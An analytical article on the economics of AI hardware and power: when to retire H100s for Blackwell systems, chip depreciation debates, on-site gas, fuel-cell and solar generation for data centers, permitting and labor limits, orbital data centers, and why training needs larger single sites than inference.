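With power to spare, the owner can install new chips beside the old ones. An old chip is then worth running as long as

value of computation × old performance per watt > yearly cost of electricity per watt

Strictly, staff and spare parts belong on the right as well.

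When a site has no spare power, an old chip has to earn enough to cover its electricity cost plus the profit a new chip could make from the same power (the power's shadow price). By Patel's figures, an H100 uses about ten cents of electricity an hour, so an owner with spare power should keep it running at almost any rent, but an owner without spare power might be right to replace it while it still earns about $2 an hour.

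A rise in the value of computing therefore keeps old chips in use for longer where power is plentiful, but makes replacing them more urgent where power is short.

### Nvidia's case for performance per watt

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that performance per watt determines a customer's revenue, because a data center with limited power can sell only as much AI output as that power will produce. This follows from the first equation above if power is the binding constraint. The argument also assumes that prices hold. If every data center upgrades, the price of AI output will probably fall and its buyers will get part of the gain. Huang has an interest in making this argument, because Nvidia sells the newer chips and would prefer buyers to think about revenue per watt rather than its prices.

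Nvidia claims that its GB300 NVL72, a system that links 72 of its graphics processing units (GPUs) in one rack, performs up to 50 times better than Hopper, the H100's generation (Eassa, *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*). IT-Online reports this as 50 times the throughput per megawatt, but TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) breaks it down into ten times the speed for each user and five times as many tokens per megawatt.

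The size of the gain depends on how fast each user wants answers. A system can serve many users slowly or a few quickly, and older chips lose much more of their total output at high speeds. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the GB300 system performed up to 100 times better than H100s, or 65 times better when both used 8-bit numbers. These are best cases, and a buyer whose customers don't need the fastest answers should expect a much smaller gain.

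Specifications can also understate a gain. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports tests of the GB300 and the closely related GB200 on a large DeepSeek model. The specifications implied a gain of at most 1.5 times, but the GB300's measured throughput was up to 2.83 times the GB200's because its larger memory allowed the model to be spread over the chips more efficiently.

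### Replacing H100s at a 100 MW site

A site with 100 MW of critical IT power illustrates the first replacement rule. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts its capacity at about 48,000 GB300s, assuming SemiAnalysis counts power as Patel does. Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts for an H100 includes cooling. Without cooling, an H100 would use roughly 1,360 watts, so the same site could hold about 74,000 of them.

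SemiAnalysis estimates the total cost of a GB300 at $2.65 an hour, which comes to $1.1 billion a year for the whole site. That total should include electricity and the building, which the owner pays for anyway, so it overstates the cost of replacing the chips. But it also leaves out income lost during the work and any new cooling equipment.

The H100s' output is worth $1.5 billion a year at $2.35 per chip-hour, the one-year contract price in March 2026. To cover $1.1 billion of extra cost, the new system must do at least 1.7 times as much work per watt:

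1 + ($1.1 billion ÷ $1.5 billion) ≈ 1.7

The table repeats the calculation for $1.00 and $0.70, which Patel gives as the H100's value in 2026 and 2027 if newer chips were plentiful.

| Value of an H100-hour | Yearly value of the site's output | Work per watt needed, compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | $1.5 billion | 1.7 times |
| $1.00 | $640 million | 2.7 times |
| $0.70 | $450 million | 3.5 times |

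TechBriefly's figure of five times as many tokens per megawatt is enough to justify replacing H100s in all three cases. A company that serves its own AI models from a full site should therefore replace them as soon as it can get the new system, provided it can sell the extra output without cutting prices much.

A company that rents out its chips, however, earns what renters will pay rather than what the chips can produce. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $2.82 an hour for an H100 in November 2026 and $3.68 for a B200, a newer Blackwell chip, although the B200 price is dated April. A B200 needs about 1,740 watts, including its share of the servers and networking. At those rents, both chips earn about $2.10 an hour per kilowatt, so the company has no reason to buy B200s to replace H100s that already work.

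This is surprising if Blackwell is several times more efficient. It may be partly because a B200 outside the NVL72 rack lacks the connections that produce some of the gain. The type of work matters too. SemiAnalysis says large models made up of many specialized parts run best on the newest racks, but H100s can still be the cheapest choice for training.

### How fast efficiency improves

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. An H100 does up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt. At 40% a year, efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7 in three years. That trend alone would justify replacing three-year-old chips at the higher rent in the table, but would barely justify it at a rent of $1.00.

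Efficiency may be improving by less than 40% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% figure but also says efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. It puts the B200, released in 2024, at about three times the efficiency of the A100 from 2020, or 32% a year. Some past gains came from calculating with less precise numbers. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so they have little left to gain that way.

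Counting only arithmetic understates the improvement in inference, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the chips' power needs grew about 1.9-fold over the same period, the work that agents could do per watt rose about 2.4-fold, far more than the 40% trend suggests. This estimate is rough and covers a single year, in which Blackwell chips replaced Hopper in most new purchases.

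Better efficiency doesn't reduce the industry's total need for power, because chips have also become cheaper for the work they do. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the improvement in performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, close to the gain in performance per watt. A dollar spent on chips therefore still buys hardware that draws roughly as much power as before, and the industry's need for electricity will grow as long as its spending on chips does.

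Owners can also save power elsewhere in the building. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs draw about 40% of the power at a large AI site running at its peak. Other server components draw about 22%, networking and other computing equipment 9%, and cooling and electrical losses 29%. If an owner could eliminate all cooling and losses, the same supply would run 1.4 times as much equipment. That is about the gain from one year of better chips, and the owner could get it only once. Halving cooling and losses would let the site run 17% more equipment.

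The servers and networking offer smaller savings, since GPUs need processors to feed them data and cables to exchange results. Even if everything except the GPUs used no power, computation would rise only 2.4-fold. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts the GPUs' share of a large data center's energy at 50 to 60%, which would make the potential savings smaller still. That share may be higher than Epoch AI's because it covers energy use over time, and cooling needs less power on cooler days.

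In the past, companies saved a lot of energy by moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to modern cloud facilities. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies start in modern facilities, so most of their future savings will have to come from chips, software and better use of the machines.

### The dispute over chip lifetimes

If companies replace chips quickly, they should also depreciate them quickly, because depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years a company expects to use it. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years but $10,000 a year over three, so assuming a longer life makes current profits look higher. The Chip Letter reports that hyperscalers assume four to six years, while critics consider two to three more realistic.

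Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, is one of those critics. Patel describes him as saying AI chips last three years or less. Burry estimated that the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). The research firm Alpine Macro replied that inference demand keeps older chips useful and that new software improves them, and said it had made the A100 two to three times faster than at launch.

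Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) supports the critics with an argument similar to the first replacement rule. In a data center short of power, newer chips can earn several times as much per kilowatt as an H100, so the H100 eventually becomes uneconomical to run. The paper also notes that H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025, and concludes that they covered little more than operating costs.

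That conclusion looks wrong. Patel's cost of $1.40 an hour for an H100 already includes the chip's purchase price, spread over five years. The A100, by then five years old, still rented for $1.35 an hour, far more than the cost of its electricity. This is good evidence that a chip can keep earning money well beyond three years, though not that it will earn enough to justify its original price.

Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it. A chip that leaves frontier training can still run finished models for customers, so we can't infer from this when its owner should switch it off.

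Rents rose soon after Burry's warning. The price of a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and some AI companies paid up to $2.40 for contracts of two to three years. Some owners renewed contracts at the rate they had charged two or three years earlier, and some of the renewals run to 2028. Most people in the market had expected H100s to become cheaper as Blackwell arrived.

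Patel explains this by whether new chips are scarce. If buyers can get as many new chips as they want, an old chip is worth only what the same work would cost on a new one, which is how he gets his estimates of $1.00 and $0.70. If new chips are scarce, the old chip is worth what its output can earn. An H100 can now run GPT-5.4, which is better and cheaper to run than GPT-4, so each hour on the chip produces more valuable work.

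Patel goes further and says an H100 is worth more now than three years ago, but rents don't quite support this. One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which also includes short-term rentals, was the same in November 2026 as in January. But a flat index can hide a shortage, because providers of short-term rentals seldom change their prices and simply sell out.

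### Why rents don't show whether power is short

The rent for an H100 includes electricity, cooling and space in a building. It could rise because chips are scarce or because powered sites are scarce, and a renter can't tell which from the price. If an H100 rents for $2.40 an hour and its electricity costs ten cents, most of the remaining $2.30 could be the value of either the chip or the powered site.

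SemiAnalysis's account suggests that both contributed to the increase, and that much of it came from demand for AI agents and open models. Rising memory prices made new servers more expensive, so some operators delayed or abandoned orders. But the price of data center space also rose.

The price difference between chip generations is also hard to interpret. Tunguz reports that the B200 rented for only $0.28 an hour more than the H200, an improved H100, in November 2025, but that the gap had widened to $1.80 by spring. He takes this as a sign that older chips lose value when new AI models need newer hardware. A power shortage would also raise the premium for efficient chips, so the wider gap fits both explanations.

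The resale price of a chip without a powered site would be a better test. If electricity were the only shortage, used H100s would sell for very little, because owners would save their power for newer chips. If chips were the main shortage, used H100s would sell for a high price and an empty, powered building would be relatively cheap.

There is little public information about these prices. Princeton CITP doubts that the resale market could absorb many chips, since buyers need power, cooling and expertise, and the companies that have these are often the ones trying to sell. The clearest evidence on prices comes from China's black market. Nvidia chips under US export restrictions more than doubled in price there in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. This fits the theory, because China has spare electricity and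 cannot buy enough chips. But black market prices also depend on how strictly governments enforce the restrictions, so they are a poor guide to what a used chip would sell for in Texas.

Retirement rates would be a second test, because if power were the tightest limit, owners would be removing working H100s to make room for Blackwell. In early 2026 they seem to have been keeping them. AI companies were renewing their H100 contracts, and most of the providers SemiAnalysis contacted had no Hopper chips coming free. By the first replacement rule, an AI company at a full site should have been eager to replace its H100s at a rent of $2.35. The most likely reason it didn't is that it couldn't get enough new chips, which supports Patel's view that the main shortage had moved back to chips. But long contracts also delay replacement, and many buildings designed for H100s would need new liquid cooling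 before they could hold GB300 racks.

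## Whether developers can generate their own power fast enough

A company whose site already uses all the electricity it can get can replace old chips with more efficient ones or build a power plant next door. On-site generation usually costs more than grid power, but it can save the company from waiting several years for a grid connection. It could keep electricity from limiting AI if companies will pay the extra cost, manufacturers can make enough generators, and regulators let companies run them.

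### What companies can afford to pay

In its December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The usual reason given is that a company that can afford the chips can also afford to overpay for electricity.

Doubling the price of power would add only about ten cents to the H100's hourly cost of $1.40. Patel says that even a plant costing $3,500 per kilowatt, instead of the usual $1,500, would add only a few cents an hour to the cost of each chip.

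His "few cents" is right if the plant outlasts the chip. An H100 draws about 1.36 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and networking, and by the IEA's figures an off-grid site needs 1.6 to 2.2 kilowatts of generators for each kilowatt of computing. An extra $2,000 per kilowatt of generators therefore adds $4,400 to $6,000 per chip, or 3 to 5 cents an hour over 15 years, before interest. If the plant's cost had to be recovered within the chip's five-year life, the extra would be 10 to 14 cents an hour, still small compared with a rent of more than $2.

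Delay costs much more than paying extra for power. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late costs a 100 MW data center in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime, so the owner should be willing to pay at least double the usual power price to open a year sooner. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) calculates that opening a 200 MW site six months early brings in $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Both examples involve the same amount of computing, because the second site is twice as large but gains half as much time. The second figure is probably higher because it counts revenue, while Carnegie counts lost value.

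Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that an off-grid power plant for a gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, and that an AI company can earn this back in 20 days because a gigawatt of inference can bring in $100 billion a year. That is far more per gigawatt than AI companies earn on average. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and Patel had expected the company to have five or six gigawatts by December, some of it for training. At the ordinary annual rent of $10 to $13 billion per gigawatt, earning back the cost of the plant would take five or six months, so it would still be worth building if the grid connection is two years away.

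### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar

The table compares the main options. The costs for small turbines, engines and fuel cells are from Pandey and colleagues and date from December 2025.

| Source | Delivery | Cost per kilowatt | Yearly manufacturing capacity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 4–6 years, including construction | about $1,500 | about 60 GW from the three main makers, including smaller turbines | Slow to get and to build |
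| Turbines derived from aircraft engines | 18–36 months, then 2–4 weeks to install | $1,700–2,000 | Mostly included in the 60 GW | Depend on scarce turbine blades |
| Piston engines | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | 3.5 GW in 2025 from INNIO, one of many makers | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Fuel cells | Weeks to install once delivered | $3,000–4,000 | 2 GW planned by the end of 2026 from Bloom Energy, the main maker | Expensive, and unproven at this scale |
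| Solar with batteries | Depends on land and permits | about $8,600 in the example below | Over 20 GW each of panels and batteries installed yearly in the US | Needs backup in poor weather |

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. The most efficient plants also use the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, converting more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. But the core of a large turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons and needs special barges and rail cars to move it. An off-grid site that uses large turbines also needs a lot of spare capacity in case one fails.

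Some gas turbines are jet engines adapted to generate electricity on the ground. They usually produce 30 to 60 MW, and some fit on two trailers. ProEnergy makes them from old Boeing 747 engines. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, plans to make 200 MW of new ones in 2027 and 2 GW in 2029. However, every gas turbine needs blades that survive extreme heat. Only four Western companies make most of these blades, and they also supply civilian and military jets.

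Piston engines run cooler than gas turbines, so manufacturers can make most of the parts from ordinary steel, iron and aluminum. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines with a total capacity of 2.3 GW to power 1.4 GW of computing. Their capacity is about 1.6 times the computing load, at the low end of the range implied by the IEA. Pandey and colleagues calculate that 500 engines would need more than 2,000 minor services a year if each were serviced every 2,000 hours.

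Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they cause little local air pollution. Their stacks last only five or six years. Fuel cells also respond slowly when chips suddenly draw more power, so owners add supercapacitors, which store electricity and release it quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, with 2.45 GW of fuel cells, would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

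Solar power needs no fuel or pipeline. If panels average 20% of their rated output, supplying a constant kilowatt takes 5 kilowatts of panels, plus about 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries to cover the night and the dimmer hours. At assumed installed prices of $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, that costs $8,600. Spread over 15 years, this would make running an H100 cost roughly ten cents an hour more than with power from a large gas plant, so by Patel's reasoning companies could afford it. Reliability is a harder problem. Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, compared with an average of 99.93% for the US grid.

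### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

In 2024 xAI turned an idle appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a 140 MW data center called Colossus 1, and had it running in 122 days. It avoided the wait for new turbines by renting truck-mounted turbines of about 16 MW each and 34 truck-mounted piston engines. Once the grid connection came, the on-site generators could become backup.

The chips' power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which strains a turbine's shaft. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the load. The turbines also reportedly lacked pollution controls. According to Ostrovsky, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

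xAI bought a warehouse for a second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, on March 7, 2025. By August 22 it had installed enough cooling for about 200 MW, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, which says that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build as much.

Colossus 2 is a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and xAI put its power plant on the Mississippi side. An xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy site in Southaven in July 2025, which moved the decision on air permits from Shelby County, Tennessee, to Mississippi. Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit because it considered them temporary. In March 2026, the state's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW. At xAI's ratio of 1.7 MW of generating capacity per MW of computing, that is enough for about 700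 MW of computing.

As of September 2026, opponents were challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. Other developers may not be able to use a similar exemption, because the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026 that federal emission standards cover all but the smallest turbines, including portable ones. Renting is also hard to repeat on a large scale because the number of mobile turbines is limited. xAI itself has ordered 1.9 GW of large turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan.

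### Whether manufacturers are making more generators

A company can get a turbine sooner by paying for another buyer's place in the queue, but the total supply grows only if manufacturers make more. Holbrook and colleagues report that one buyer paid 16% above the original price for such a place, or 46% once all costs are included.

Such trades can still help AI companies as a group. Some sellers are speculators who ordered turbines without a data center to power, so a sale moves the equipment to someone who can use it. AI developers also compete with utilities for turbines. When a developer wins, AI gets more power, but the utility has to delay a plant that might have supplied other data centers through the grid.

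The main turbine makers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to raise production to 24 GW a year, which would only restore the level of 2007 to 2016. Its predecessor shipped over 60 GW in 2001, shortly before orders collapsed. Siemens Energy plans to go from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028–2030. Higher turbine prices may do little to speed up expansion, because the blade makers are much smaller than the turbine makers they supply and would suffer most if the AI boom ended. Blade makers also need materials such as yttrium, which is under Chinese export controls. By September 2026, the first available turbine delivery slots were after 2030.

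Makers of other equipment are growing faster. INNIO, whose Jenbacher engines will power OpenAI's Shackelford campus, expects to grow from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030, and Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. Pandey and colleagues counted 12 companies with US data center orders of more than 400 MW each in December 2025. Nine months later, Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 with orders of at least several hundred megawatts. This supports Patel's claim that builders have alternatives when one kind of generator sells out.

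Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generators to run AI, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in 2026. Anthropic and Meta have each ordered 300 to 500 MW of small gas engines from Enchanted Rock, and Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. At 1.6 to 2.2 GW of generators per gigawatt of computing, the 75 GW would support 34 to 47 GW of computing. Only about 3 GW was due to be running in the United States by the end of 2026.

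### Permits, pipelines and workers

Developers who have ordered generators still need air permits to run them. In the US, permit requirements depend on how much a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. Plants that use engines or simple gas turbines usually need a full federal review if they would emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant, and that review can add years. In an example from Holbrook and colleagues, a plant with good pollution controls emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour and reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW. A plant for a gigawatt of computing would emit six to eight times that threshold. Around Dallas and Houston, where the air fails the federal ozone standard, the threshold is 25 tons, which a 26 MW plant would reach.

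Developers can agree to run a plant for fewer hours to stay under the emissions threshold. New Mexico's regulators doubted such a promise at Project Jupiter because the developer had asked for a limit of 248.9 tons, just under the threshold, on a part of the plant that could have emitted 521 tons. The developer lowered the limit to 245 tons, but gave up on turbines after the state received 7,155 public comments and agreed to hold a hearing.

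Cleaner equipment doesn't always end local opposition. The replacement fuel cells would emit only about 37 tons a year, yet in August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process for them too. In Ohio, the city of Hilliard appealed the permit for a 73 MW fuel-cell plant at an Amazon data center. But permits can be much easier to get in other states. Texas approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a fee of $900.

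Gas is plentiful in the United States. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that AI will require a 10 to 20% increase in US gas production, and that exports will add about as much demand. It describes this as technically feasible, with institutions and regulation as the likely main obstacles. Pipelines are harder to get. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line that will serve Meta's Hyperion campus through the local utility's plants should take 19 months from the federal application to the first gas delivery. A line built entirely within Texas needs far fewer approvals.

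Project Jupiter's pipeline missed its contract date of August 15, 2026, before regulators had approved a route. Holbrook and colleagues estimated that gas could arrive in April or May 2027 and that the plant could reach full output in mid-2028. Their estimate is more optimistic than SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast of first power in 2029, but it depends on the project overcoming several more obstacles.

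Some announced plants don't have enough gas under contract. The developer of the Nexus Hubbard campus has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines but has applied for permits for 5,230 MW. Either it will sign more gas contracts or it asked for much more capacity than it expects to build.

A shortage of electricians could delay data centers whether or not they use grid power. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Crusoe's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers. At the same ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has only about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel agrees that labor is a major constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. But he thinks developers can reduce on-site work by having factories, mostly in Asia, assemble large sections of the data center.

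Holbrook and colleagues estimate that factory assembly cuts the on-site hours of licensed electricians by 85%. They also expect a shortage of 288,000 construction workers in 2027. On-site generation makes the shortage worse because the power plant accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the peak workforce at a gigawatt campus. Large gas plants also need boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200.

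### Patel's forecast for 2030

Patel expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to be behind the meter. A data center with its own generators may still import power from the grid or keep a connection as backup, so behind the meter doesn't necessarily mean off the grid. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that on-site generation will power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. It expects the grid to add barely 15 GW of effective capacity a year for all users, rising to more than 20 GW by 2030. Patel runs the firm that published this forecast, so it isn't independent support for his own.

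Latitude Media's *Behind-the-meter generation is picking up traction* puts on-site generation at about a third of the data center power market and asks whether that share will last. The figure presumably refers to new projects, because most existing data centers use the grid.

Whether on-site generation can supply half of the capacity added in 2030 depends on how much companies add in total. If the 3 GW expected to be running at the end of 2026 doubled every year, it would reach 48 GW in 2030. The 24 GW added that year would be more than half of the 30 to 40 GW of worldwide additions that the IEA's and EPRI's forecasts imply. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect additions in the United States alone to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. To supply half of those 84 GW, on-site capacity would have to grow about 2.25-fold a year and reach roughly 77 GW. The 75 GW of generator orders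 would cover most of the equipment needed in the first case but only about half in the second. In both cases, developers would also need permits, gas and workers for four more years of very fast growth.

Lower reliability standards make it easier for developers to generate their own power. Many of the AI data centers Meta builds for itself aim to be available only 99% of the time and have no backup generators, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. An off-grid site with that target needs fewer spare engines than one that has to match the grid's reliability.

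Companies could also use their own generation only at peak hours, when the grid has no capacity to spare. Patel suggests that batteries and plants that run only at peak times could free about 200 GW for data centers, though he concedes that the regulation would be difficult. Ostrovsky more cautiously estimates 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, all at peak times, which is equivalent to running on their own power for 22 hours a year. A generator that runs so rarely would use little fuel and cause little pollution, but the data center would still have to wait for a grid connection.

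### Data centers in orbit

Musk proposes putting the chips in space to avoid slow permits and scarce turbines. Solar panels in orbit can run almost constantly, and their electricity is free once they are there. He also argues that companies will never get permits for hundreds of gigawatts on Earth, even if they can find enough generators.

Patel replies that free electricity saves too little, because energy is only 10 to 15% of the cost of a cluster. Chips also fail often. About 15% of Blackwell chips have to be removed after installation, and some go back to the manufacturer. Musk says failures become rare after an initial period, so a company could test the chips on the ground first. Patel answers that testing the chips, taking the systems apart, launching them and restarting them would take months. A six-month delay would use up a tenth of a chip's five-year life.

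At the rents quoted earlier, that delay would cost $5 to $6.5 billion per gigawatt, about as much as a complete off-grid power plant on Earth. Putting the chips in orbit would therefore make sense only if they would otherwise wait much longer for power on the ground.

Large AI models also run on many chips that constantly exchange data. Starlink satellites now communicate at about 100 gigabits a second, while each chip in a data center has its own, faster connection. Patel expects laser links in space to be more expensive and less reliable than the mass-produced parts in data centers. Cooling is also harder in orbit, which would prevent designers from running chips hotter to get more work from each one.

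Patel's main objection is that orbital data centers would need the same scarce chips as those on the ground. He thinks they could become worthwhile once chips are plentiful and land and energy are the tighter limits, perhaps around 2035. Musk expects companies to have more chips than they can power long before then. If he is right, Patel's objection no longer applies, but a company would still have to show that it could launch a data center sooner than it could buy piston engines and get a permit in Texas.

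## Why a training run meets a power limit sooner than inference

A gigawatt of electricity is harder to get at one site than across several. Ordinary large-scale training needs its power in one place because all the chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results. Inference can be spread across sites because chips processing different users' questions don't depend on each other.

### One large supply or many small ones

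In the simplest kind of large training run, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and calculates how the parameters should change to better fit its share of a batch of data. The groups then average their results over the network and apply the same change to every copy. A group that finishes early has to wait for the others, because it needs the updated parameters to start the next batch.

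Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest group needs, plus the time for the exchange. Slow connections between distant sites would leave expensive chips idle at every step, so developers put the chips in one building or in several close together. The chips' power use also rises and falls together, which probably explains the sudden jumps of 10 to 20 MW at xAI's first Memphis data center.

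Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. One rack of 72 GB300s has enough memory for a very large model, and by the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) it draws about 160 kilowatts. A site with 50 MW for computing could hold about 300 of these racks, each serving different users. For a company with several sites,

inference capacity = the sum of the power at all its sites

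largest ordinary training run = the power at its largest site

Suppose a region's grid has twenty sites with spare capacity, each enough for 50 MW of computing. Together they can serve 1 GW of inference, but the largest ordinary training run they can host is 50 MW. That would have been enough for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in early 2023 on a cluster drawing 22 MW, according to EPRI. The largest runs of 2025, however, drew 100 to 150 MW. A run designed to use 1 GW for three months would take five years at one of these sites, and competitors with better chips would overtake it long before it finished.

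The 1 GW for inference is an upper limit, because the pockets share power plants and transmission lines. Each substation might have room for another 50 MW even if the region can't generate enough to supply all twenty at peak demand.

### How fast the largest site has grown

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the critical IT power of the largest site was doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. That is slightly faster than the yearly doubling that Pilz and colleagues had found for earlier AI supercomputers. The table lists the record holders and includes a newer Epoch AI figure for November 2026.

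| Date | Largest site | Critical IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1, Tennessee | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
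| November 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta, Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,676 MW |
| March 2028 (projected) | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 (projected) | Microsoft, Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

The ten-month figure is based on only six records set up to June 2026, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own earlier record. The 90% confidence interval runs from 8 to 13 months. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and power estimates to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year.

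The three sites due in 2028 would have about half the power that the trend predicts. A separate line fitted to the projected sites rises 1.5-fold a year, doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown because construction plans change and the line has only five points.

The largest data center also may not be able to host a training run of the same size. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an operator or hardware owner, even if no network connects them.

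Supplying so much power in one place is difficult because a single site can need a large share of the local utility's peak demand. In Memphis, Colossus 1 drew 5% of the utility's peak demand when the site's capacity was about 150 MW, according to EPRI, which implies a peak of roughly 3 GW. Colossus 2's computing equipment could now draw about 40% of that, not counting cooling.

Even so, developers have found large sites sooner than some forecasters expected. *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), a report from the US research institute RAND, projected that training could need up to 1 GW at a single site by 2028. Two sites had passed 1 GW by November 2026, though neither owner is known to have used a whole site for one training run.

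The largest AI site's power capacity seems to have grown 2.3-fold a year, slightly faster than AI's total power capacity at about 1.9-fold, although the difference is within the uncertainty of the two figures. If electricity at single sites had already been holding training back, the largest site would probably have grown more slowly than the total. Anthropic also uses Colossus 2, which suggests that xAI doesn't need the whole site for its own next model.

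### How computing divides among uses

Most of the computing that AI companies pay for doesn't go into final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only around $500 million paid for the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs also took a minority of research computing at the Chinese company Z.ai (12%) and its competitor MiniMax (23%).

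The table also includes inference. OpenAI's inference spending for 2024 comes from Epoch AI. Its 2025 split comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Anthropic's split comes from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. All of these estimates rely at least partly on press reports.

| | Research and training | Final runs alone | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 7% | 26% |
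| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | no estimate | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | no estimate | 40% |

In 2025, Epoch AI described the industry's power use as split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. The training share is much larger than OpenAI's 7%, presumably because it includes more than the final runs of released models.

Inference's share of computing costs has probably grown since then. Anthropic's computing costs were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $9 billion. If research and training had still taken 60% of those costs, inference would have cost only 22 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 60 cents in 2025. Anthropic could have cut inference costs that much in a year, but a larger share for inference seems more likely.

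A training run can use a small share of a developer's computing for the year and still require a large site, because the developer concentrates that computing in a few months. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024, so it averaged perhaps 0.4 GW. Seven percent of that is 28 MW, averaged over the year. If OpenAI had put it all into one three-month run, the run would have needed about 110 MW, close to EPRI's figure for the largest runs of 2025.

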